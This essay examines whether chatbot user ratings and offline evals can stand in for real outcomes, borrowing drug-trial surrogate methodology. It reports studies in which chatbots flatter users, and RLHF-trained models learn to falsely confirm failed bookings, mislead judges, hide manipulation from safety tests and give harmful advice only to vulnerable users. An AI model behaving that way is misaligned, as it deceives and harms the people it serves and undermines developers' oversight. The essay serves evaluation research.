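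The last Prentice criterion requires approval to capture the whole effect of flattery. If it did, these results would roughly mean that people who rate a reply more highly are less willing to reconcile, so a high rating would be a warning sign. Otherwise, approval would fail the criterion.

In all three experiments, ratings rose while outcomes worsened, which counts against the trial-level validity of ratings. The drugs in CAST similarly suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths. But the three experiments tested much the same treatment, so they don't show how often this happens across the many kinds of change that developers make.

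In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and told the others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the label had no detectable effect on their willingness to repair the relationship. In the experiment with 804 people, flattery also raised rated quality by 0.64 points, but willingness fell by 1.34. The increase in rated quality alone therefore could not show whether willingness had fallen.

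Willingness to repair a relationship is itself a surrogate for whether people apologise and whether the relationship is better for it a year later. Participants reported their willingness right after one conversation, and people often don't do what they say they will. Repair also isn't always the better outcome. The forum's readers had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The effect on willingness was less than half as large in the real conflicts as in the imagined ones.

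A bigger problem is that the experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results resemble a comparison of two drugs without a placebo. Flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing. Choosing replies by user ratings would favour the wrong reply in either case, but a developer deciding how to change an ordinary chatbot would want to know which effect occurred.

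### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral group and a longer follow-up. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. To make the neutral chatbot, they had a model edit any remaining validation out of each reply. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics on which uncritical support could do some damage, such as ending a friendship.

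Users of the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice than users of the other two. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Its advice was more self-focused than that of the other chatbots.

The effects on other parts of participants' lives were small. Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen four main outcomes in advance. Compared with the neutral chatbot, flattery had no detectable effect on three of them: how well participants felt other people understood them, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. The fourth was the gap between how inclined participants were to ask people close to them for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot. This gap was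 0.37 points smaller with flattery, on a 7-point scale.

The most direct sign of harm is that participants with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This was an exploratory measure and the difference is small, though it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their general mood was no worse than other chatbot users'.

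A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, is not easy to reconcile with the results of Cheng and colleagues. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who had used a neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other person's point of view. The critical replies could therefore explain much of the gap in the earlier experiments. However, flattery may affect blame and willingness to apologise differently.

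How much flattery raised ratings also depended on how the question was worded. When 391 people rated a single conversation, the flattering chatbot scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for making them feel validated and 0.54 higher for emotional support. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07, well within chance. In another experiment, 500 people talked to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people were more likely than the other participants to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

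A developer could therefore learn more by asking users whether a reply was useful than by asking which chatbot they prefer. This would not fully solve the problem, because participants who had used the flattering chatbot for three weeks rated its conversations as more helpful.

### An accurate assistant that users liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another to be mildly agreeable, and a third to be strongly agreeable, and left the fourth as it was. All four answered 53% to 54% of general knowledge questions correctly, but they differed when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, as the table shows.

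The table also gives results from two groups of real people. In one, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with the chatbot and rated it on a 5-point scale. In the other, 198 people wrote emails and revised them using the chatbot's feedback. An AI grader then scored the emails from 0 to 5 without knowing which version of the chatbot each person had used.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version | Improvement in writing score |
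|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 81.9% | – | +0.34 |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.24 |

People were least satisfied with the most accurate version. They also found it the least respectful, even though it was instructed to be respectful. A developer choosing by satisfaction would have picked the unmodified version, which abandoned far more correct answers under pressure.

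The strongly agreeable version had the largest drop in accuracy, ending with 51 percentage points fewer correct answers than the unmodified one, but users' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. An A/B test based on those ratings would not have detected the drop.

Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Questions about a four-day week have no right answer, so the people rating the chatbots rarely had a chance to see one back down on a fact. The instructions also changed the chatbots' tone, and people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement. If so, a developer might be able to restore the ratings without losing accuracy.

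The two versions differed in user approval but were about equal on the only outcome measured in people's own work. After adjustment for the quality of the first draft, the final emails written with the accurate version scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the unmodified version (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). The interval excludes a large difference, but writing a complaint about a noisy neighbour may be too easy a task to reveal one.

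### Votes on real conversations

These experiments used paid volunteers, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for what they call disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows whether this happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. For example, a conversation has a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if the chatbot confirms their delusions.

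Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. On a set that people also rated, over 95% of the models' classifications were within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale. The most common severe problem was potential to distort reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. A problem this rare has almost no effect on average ratings, however the affected users rate their conversations.

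The evidence on approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment and in every subject area.

The pattern changed when there was evidence in the transcript that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had come to believe something false still got more thumbs-ups than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators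 because of these beliefs, and most expressed no regret.

This is mixed evidence of individual-level validity. Votes reflected harm only when users had noticed it, and unnoticed harm sometimes even received positive votes. However, the link between regret and low ratings is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified harm by finding an expression of regret in the same conversation. A user who sent the message, regretted it a week later and never came back would count as satisfied.

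#### Why the votes can't give a treatment effect

Users were not randomly assigned to conversations with more or less validation, so the two groups may differ in many other ways. These results therefore do not establish that validation leads users to give more thumbs-ups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that whatever a chatbot says, people looking for reassurance give it a thumbs-up 90% of the time and everyone else does so 60% of the time. If people looking for reassurance account for 80% of validating conversations and 10% of other conversations, then 84% of validating conversations and 63% of the others get a thumbs-up. Validation appears to add 21 percentage points, even though it has no effect on anyone's vote. Such data could also hide a real effect if the people who get the most validation are hard to please.

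Users also chose whether to vote, and each vote covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell which reply a user liked. We also don't know how the same user would have voted on a franker conversation. Sharma and colleagues don't blame any particular model for the rise in disempowerment potential that they found over the year. The rise began around the time Anthropic released new models, but the kinds of people who vote, or what they are willing to tell a chatbot, may have changed too.

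In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised approval when researchers decided who received it. The Claude data also show an association between flattery and approval among real users with their own problems. Neither study followed those users to see what happened to them.

### Goodhart's law in training

So far the ratings have only been used to evaluate finished chatbots. When developers also train on the ratings, they can cause reward over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law in which the training score keeps rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse.

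An invented example shows how this happens. A chatbot books flights, and sometimes its first attempt fails without the user seeing the error. It can then do one of three things:

- It reports the error, which gets a thumbs-up 30% of the time.
- It finds another flight that suits the user, which gets one 60% of the time.
- It falsely confirms the original booking, which gets one 90% of the time, because users vote before they find out.

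Each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of reply in proportion to its approval. Relative to honest error reports, new flights become twice as common each round and false confirmations three times as common.

| Rounds of training | Reports the error | Finds another flight | Falsely confirms | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 37% |
| 2 | 47% | 48% | 5% | 48% |
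| 4 | 16% | 67% | 17% | 60% |
| 7 | 2% | 53% | 45% | 73% |
| 10 | 0% | 26% | 74% | 82% |

Over the first four rounds of training on approval, the share of these users who get a flight rises from 20% to 67%, and approval rises with it. A developer who compared the two after each of these rounds would conclude that approval was an excellent surrogate for getting users a flight. Over the next six rounds, approval climbs from 60% to 82%, but the share of users with a real flight falls to 26%. The only sign of this in the early rounds is a small but growing number of lies.

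Choosing a drug by its marker is like one round of this process. In the example, one round raises false confirmations only from 1% to about 2.5%. The danger comes from repeating the selection on the model's latest replies.

#### Simulated users who reward lies

Before OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs votes, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on votes from users simulated by language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes four settings, one of which was a booking assistant whose tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error. Over training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if there had been no error.

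In the other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in people who wanted support for it, leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. The model had already gone through safety training and behaved well in most of these settings at the start, but the bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only some users reward bad advice. They described some simulated therapy users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and give them harmful advice, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

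Manipulation of the vulnerable 2% of users would be hard to detect from average approval. If it raised their thumbs-up rate from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. Only people whose approval had risen would be harmed, which is an example of VanderWeele's lack of transitivity.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training between rounds reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests, so the models looked safer than they were. Having another model filter out bad conversations before training worked better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

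All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The study is good evidence of what training does when users reward bad advice, but it can't show how many real users do. The Claude data suggest that at least some real users thank a chatbot for confirming a delusion.

#### Human judges and a failed replication

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training one model to predict which replies people will approve and then training the chatbot to score well on those predictions. In the study, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing and engineering students judged the programs, with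 ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers knew which answers were right, so they could compare approval with correctness. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose in all three versions of the experiment. The judges also accepted many more wrong answers.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
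|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of human judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, scored by a model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The programming task shows why a reasonable marker can fail. The judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct, so approval was informative about individual programs. But the judges mostly checked a program by writing a few simple tests, and training on the two easiest tests produced incorrect programs that passed such checks and were harder to read.

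These results are much less secure than they looked in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attribute a significant part of the findings to major bugs (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the setup for one experiment, the training score and the true outcome improved together, and the model's accuracy rose above 70%.

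They re-ran only one of the experiments, and they compared the training score with accuracy without recruiting new judges. The programming result has therefore not been retested, and it needs to be before anyone relies on it. In a forum post about the replication, they say they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, which they think has already happened in real products. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users, so he takes the danger seriously.

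Sharma and colleagues more recently tested a training score closer to the ones developers use. They wrote 360 prompts that invite a disempowering reply, such as a request to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Then they picked the replies that scored highest on a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, whereas users had favoured such replies in their raw votes. A training score that includes honesty thus seems safer than votes alone, though it didn't reduce the problem much. The test was fairly gentle, because picking the best of 32 replies is closer to screening compounds than to training over many rounds.

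### When ratings match the outcome

People are sometimes more satisfied with the better answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer" (2026)* compared how satisfied people were with genuine answers, hallucinations (false answers that a model makes up) and refusals to answer. Each participant saw 18 replies. In all five versions of the experiment, people were more satisfied with genuine answers than with hallucinations (p < 0.001 in each).

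This, like OpenAI's remark about what a thumbs-down usually means, supports using ratings to compare individual replies. The support is weaker where users can't spot false answers. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, judges paid to look for mistakes accepted 30% to 47% of wrong answers even before the models had trained on approval.

People can also correct their own expectations once they have used a system. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes (2026)*, participants did a pointing task with sham help that they believed came from an AI. They expected to do better with it but did not, and afterwards they rated how the task had gone no higher than without it. This favours asking users after they have tried a product for a while rather than relying on their enthusiasm beforehand. Even so, many participants described the sham help as "smoother" or "faster",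 so their comments were less accurate than their ratings.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen (2026)*, some people talked to the kind of partner they had chosen, an AI or a human, and others to the kind they hadn't. People who chose an AI and got one reported a better experience, but the AI's replies were no more empathetic with them than with people who had wanted a human. A chatbot's regular users have chosen it, so a rise in their satisfaction may partly reflect which users have stayed.

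Of these studies, *Bloom (2025)* comes closest to a trial with a health outcome. It tested a tool that uses a language model to help people become more active. Users rated the quality of its advice higher than the control group rated theirs, and their satisfaction with their level of activity rose by 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 in the control group. But their activity rose by 334 MET-minutes, compared with 345 in the control group. MET-minutes weight time spent moving by how strenuous it is, and at the usual weighting for walking, each increase equals a little over 100 minutes of walking.

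Both groups improved, so a test without a control group would have shown approval and activity rising together, and researchers might have credited the tool with both. Participants reported their own activity, and people who like a tool may overstate how much it helped them. That bias would have favored the tool, so it can't explain why the tool showed no advantage over the control.

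## Testing whether a metric can decide AI releases

A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks can't run a long study of each new version, and even an ordinary A/B test is slow. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant at Meta for which each test takes seven days and can compare only a handful of the versions teams want to try.

A cheaper option is an offline test (often called an eval), in which the developer runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks and scores its replies without involving users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a good offline score is enough to release a change without an A/B test. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats each product change as a drug trial, with the effect on the offline score as the surrogate and the effect in an A/B test as the true outcome.

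His main example is a customer support chatbot. Offline, an AI judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly. The true outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays solved for seven days, without a handover to a human or another request for help.

### Why a valid score isn't enough

Developers usually validate an offline test by checking whether its judge agrees with people about individual replies, or whether the test ranks models in the same order as people do. Neither check tests trial-level validity, which is whether a change that raises the score also improves the outcome.

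Schultzberg proves that a score can meet the last Prentice criterion within every experiment and still have no trial-level validity. The table lists four changes that fit his proof.

| Change | Effect on score | Effect of each extra point of score on the outcome | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only through the score, so the criterion holds in all four experiments. But a developer who learns that a similar change raised the score by 2 points still has a 50% chance of being wrong about whether that change helps.

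A score can also fail the last Prentice criterion in every experiment and still be an ideal guide to which changes to release. Suppose each change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, so the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. If users' scores also vary for reasons unrelated to their outcomes, users of the new version will have better outcomes than users of the old one with the same score, and the criterion will fail.

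Developers have no natural way to check the Prentice criterion for an offline test, because the test scores replies and the A/B test measures users. They can still compare how past changes affected offline scores with how they affected A/B results.

### From noisy records to a release rule

The developer needs a record of many past changes and their measured effects on the offline score and the outcome. Random error in both measurements makes the relationship between the two effects look weaker than it is.

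In the support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 points), and measurement error adds 1. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and error in the A/B tests adds 0.09. So true effects account for 80% of the variation in measured score effects, but only 50% of the variation in measured outcome effects. A true R² of 0.6 would be measured as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, and a company that didn't correct for the error might discard a useful test.

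To correct for the error, Schultzberg subtracts its average variance, which companies can calculate from the standard errors of their experiments, and then recalculates R². He simulated records of 200 changes in which the true R² was 0.5 and half the variation in each measurement was error. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high, though a typical corrected estimate was still off by about 0.17.

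The corrected figures give a prediction for a new change that raises the measured score by x points:

predicted effect on outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

Here 0.5 and 0.05 are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome. True effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the company accepts a 10% risk that a released change does nothing or does harm, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.28 points. That requires a score gain of at least 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect. If the score falls by 3.02 points or more, the chance that the change helps is at most 10%, so the company rejects it. The company runs an A/B test on changes with scores between these two thresholds.

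| True R² | Score gain needed for release | Released without an A/B test | Rejected without an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, higher than most medical surrogates achieve, more than half of the changes still need an A/B test.

#### Mixing different kinds of change

The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. He simulated a company that combined two kinds of change, one with an R² of 0.72 and the other with 0.02, for a combined R² of 0.27. When the company accepted a 5% risk and applied the combined rule to the weaker kind, 10.6% of the changes it released were useless or harmful. A rule based on the weaker kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change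 to an A/B test.

The problem is worse if nobody knows that there are two kinds of change. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group in which the score was a weak and misleading guide. The method estimated the overall R² almost exactly, but 26% of releases were mistakes, although the company had accepted only 10%.

How well a metric predicts test results can depend on the kind of change being tested, as it did for Meta's assistant. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict from a conversation whether the user would return within six hours, and used its scores to predict the results of A/B tests. In eight later tests with 113 comparisons, the raw score made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 had the wrong direction. All 31 were for comparisons between models from different capability tiers.

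The researchers had also fixed in advance a formula that combined the score with other information, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower tier than the old one. Of its 75 predictions, 58 were right and none had the wrong direction. But when both models were in the same tier, the formula's advantage over the raw score was small enough to be due to chance. The offline score was useful only after the developer accounted for the kind of change being judged.

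### When an AI judge treats two versions differently

Testing on more tasks reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is systematically harsher on one version. Suppose the old version resolves 63% of problems and the new version resolves 65%, a real gain of 2 percentage points.

| | Old version | New version, judge equally accurate | New version, judge less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
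| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Good replies that the judge accepts | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Bad replies that the judge accepts | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All replies that the judge accepts | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Reported gain | – | +1.70 | −0.25 |

A judge that makes the same mistakes on both versions shrinks the measured gain but doesn't change its direction. If the judge misses three more of every 100 good replies from the new version than from the old, perhaps because it is unused to the new style, the measured gain becomes a loss. Testing on more tasks would make the company more confident in that wrong result.

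People can detect the bias by labelling a sample of replies from both versions. Without those labels, a company that knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by up to 3 points can't conclude much from the reported −0.25, because the true change could be anything from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

Real AI judges make different mistakes on different versions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on code from 20 pairs of coding systems with the results of running that code. In 32 of 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors detectably distorted the comparison between the two systems. The judges were also more likely to accept failed code from more capable systems. In a separate set of customer service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a habit that didn't affect the tasks' own scoring.

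Schultzberg's formula for the judge's bias also applies to users' votes. In the earlier invented example of a flattering update, it splits the 14-point rise in thumbs-ups into a 4-point loss from less helpful replies and an 18-point gain from more generous voting. To measure the two effects in practice, a developer would have to check a sample of votes on each version against an independent assessment of the same replies.

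### The Upworthy test

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted how often they clicked. He took one headline change from each of 183 tests. For the offline score, the AI model GPT-4o-mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to make them click.

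The corrected R² between score effects and click effects was 0.023. Measurement error can't explain such a weak relationship, because about 93% of the variation in score effects and 74% of the variation in click effects was real. To release a headline without an A/B test at 10% risk, the rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would have gone to an A/B test.

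This is good evidence that the rule can reject a useless surrogate. It is weak evidence about offline tests in general, because the judge gave higher scores to clearer headlines while the outcome was clicks, and readers may well click on a headline because it is unclear. The analysis also combined ten kinds of headline change, with only 9 to 27 examples of each. R² reached 0.15 for one kind, but the samples were too small to show whether the relationship was real for any of them.

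R² is the same in both directions, so a headline's effect on clicks also explained only about 2% of the variation in its effect on clarity. Clicks are a sign of approval, somewhat like thumbs votes, and clarity is arguably closer to what serves readers. An editor who chose headlines by clicks would have learned almost nothing about which were clearer. The comparison with chatbots is rough, because a headline is much simpler than a conversation and an AI judge scored the clarity.

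### Audits after the rule is in use

Once a company starts using the rule, it stops collecting the data that would show whether the rule still works. In the support example, it runs A/B tests only on changes that move the score by between −3.02 and 2.94 points. It releases any change above that range without a test, so it never measures that change's true effect. Schultzberg proves that the data from the remaining A/B tests are compatible with any rate of bad releases, from 0% to 100%.

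The danger is greatest if developers find ways to raise the score without helping customers, as Goodhart's law would predict. Schultzberg simulated a company that considered 150 changes in each period and released about 19 of them without an A/B test. From the seventh period on, each point that a change added to the true score beyond the first 2 made the change less beneficial on average. The share of bad releases rose to 31%, or about six per period. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

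His remedy is an audit experiment, in which the company runs A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise release without a test. Auditing 40% of these changes detected the problem in 96% of simulations, after a median of 3.5 periods. Over the rest of the simulation, the number of bad releases fell from 59 to 23.

The selection has to be random because a team that chose its own audits might pick the changes it was already unsure about, whose results wouldn't represent the rest. The company also knows that if the rule still works, the audited changes should improve the outcome by an average of 0.38 points.

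At this rate the company would run about eight audits per period. The audits needn't delay a release, since the company can give most users the new version and keep a small group on the old one. Schultzberg leaves open what the best audit rate is, but a company that releases few changes without a test needs to audit a large share of them to learn anything.

### Short-term metrics for long-term results

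Technology companies faced a related problem before chatbots. They want to know whether a change will keep customers for months, but their A/B tests usually last weeks. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) explains one popular solution, the surrogate index, proposed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. A company uses past records to learn how customers' characteristics and early behaviour predict their long-term outcomes. In a new experiment, it predicts each customer's long-term outcome from the first few weeks, then compares the average prediction in the two groups.

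The surrogate index assumes that the early measurements together satisfy the last Prentice criterion, and that the relationship in the old records still holds in the new experiment. Using many early measurements makes a change less likely to have an effect that bypasses all of them. However, *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that confounding can cause the surrogate paradox, where a change raises early engagement but lowers the number of customers who stay.

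A permanent change also keeps affecting customers after the early measurements end. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Hands Make Light Work* that both assumptions failed in data from the delivery company DoorDash. Their alternative resembles a meta-analysis of drug trials. They use 196 past experiments to predict a change's effect after 55 days directly from its effects in the first 20, basing each new experiment's prediction on the past ones it most resembles.

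Short-term data can predict long-term effects well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the actual effect on 18-month revenue. But when a company chose whom to target using only revenue from the first one to six months, it did no better than its existing policy.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger check at Netflix, using tests that compared 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms with existing ones. The researchers used the first 14 days to predict the result after 63 days, and report that the prediction and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Their figures for how often each method found no significant effect imply that agreement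 can't have exceeded about 92%. Either figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that never found any effect would have agreed 79% of the time.

The prediction was more useful for choosing what to launch. None of the versions it supported launching were significantly harmful at 63 days, and 79% of them also passed the 63-day test. It missed 35% of the versions that passed, but a company could make up for that by running about 53% more of the shorter tests.

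Netflix's surrogate was the same metric as the outcome, measured earlier, and the first 14 days were part of the 63-day outcome. This gave it a large advantage over user ratings, which aren't an early measurement of alignment.

#### When early results point the wrong way

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most thought effects seldom change direction between the short and long run. The exceptions include changes to the quality of what users see.

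| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | Activity rose in the first month | Activity was lower after two years |
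| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining searches | People came back less often |

In all four cases, a company that relied on the early result would have preferred the worse product. Flattery also changes the quality of what users see, so chatbot updates may be closer to these exceptions than to the typical experiment. Companies also tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so their long-term records contain few harmful changes.

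Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for running at least some long experiments when companies validate a surrogate. Longer experiments help when people eventually abandon a worse product, but not if they keep returning to a chatbot that is bad for them.

### Testing ratings against an audited outcome

Schultzberg's method uses measures such as engagement, revenue or the share of problems resolved as the true outcome. For a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot is aligned, these measures are themselves surrogates. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had done best in its A/B test, so a perfect rule based on this method would also have released it, and sooner.

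Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and use their predictions only to choose which versions to A/B test. A user who returns to Meta's assistant within six hours may have found it useful, or may be returning because it wasn't. A satisfaction score has a similar weakness. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) mentions a support system that passes hard cases and frustrated users to humans and keeps the easy ones. The system's satisfaction score could rise without any customer getting better help.

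Validating each step separately doesn't show that offline scores predict alignment. If offline scores predicted ratings with an R² of 0.6, and ratings predicted alignment with an R² of 0.6, the R² between offline scores and alignment could be as low as 0.04. The part of the ratings that offline scores predict may be mostly unrelated to alignment.

A developer could instead apply Schultzberg's method with user ratings as the surrogate and an audited outcome as the truth. It would need a record of many updates, including for each one:

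- the effect on user ratings in an A/B test, with its standard error
- the effect on an audited outcome, such as the share of replies that misreport what the system did, with its standard error
- the kind of change, including whether the developer had trained the model on ratings

Updates trained on ratings are the most likely to raise ratings without improving the outcome that ratings are meant to predict. If the developer analyzed them together with other updates, ratings could seem more reliable for judging them than they are.

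The record also has to include updates that the developer rejected. In Schultzberg's example, the records included only changes that had passed an earlier offline check, and a surrogate with a true R² of 0.6 appeared perfect. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a similar problem in published collections of A/B tests on web pages, which contain mostly tests that the new page won. An AI judge that always prefers the new page gets about 75% to 85% of them right while providing no useful information.

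Ratings and outcomes should come from different users, because chance differences between the groups being compared would otherwise affect both measures. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.5 made an R² of 0.6 look like 0.98. Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly splitting each experiment's users in half and estimating the effect on ratings from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other.

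The audits would have to be large. Suppose that about 2% of replies misreport what the system did, and that the true effects of updates on this rate have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. For 80% of the variation in measured effects to come from true differences between updates, auditors would have to check about 17,000 replies from each version, or 3.5 million for 100 updates and their control groups. An AI judge would have to check most of the replies, and people would have to label samples from both versions to test the judge for bias. Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations in their study of Claude, so audits of this size are feasible for a large developer.

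None of the collections of experiments from Upworthy, Meta, Netflix and DoorDash pairs user ratings with an audited outcome, though developers may hold such data privately. OpenAI measured the share of sycophantic replies in its early A/B tests of GPT-5. If it did the same for every update and kept the ratings, it would gradually collect this paired data as part of its normal work. It could learn something well before it had 100 updates, because showing that a surrogate is poor takes far fewer trials than confirming that one is good.

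## Safeguards when a surrogate is accepted without proof

A developer that starts recording ratings and audited outcomes today still has to decide on next month's update before it knows whether the ratings predict the outcomes. Drug regulators have the same problem, because patients may die in the years it takes to validate a surrogate. The FDA therefore accepts some unproven surrogates, but only for serious diseases, and it requires the company to measure the true outcome afterwards.

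### Grades of surrogate

The FDA sorts surrogates into three grades. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale, such as a known mechanism or a link in patient records, but not enough clinical data to validate it. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Under the statute quoted in FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support ordinary approval, while a reasonably likely one can support only accelerated approval, which is provisional.

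The middle grade does not give much protection by itself. Before CAST, the suppression of extra heartbeats could easily have qualified for it.

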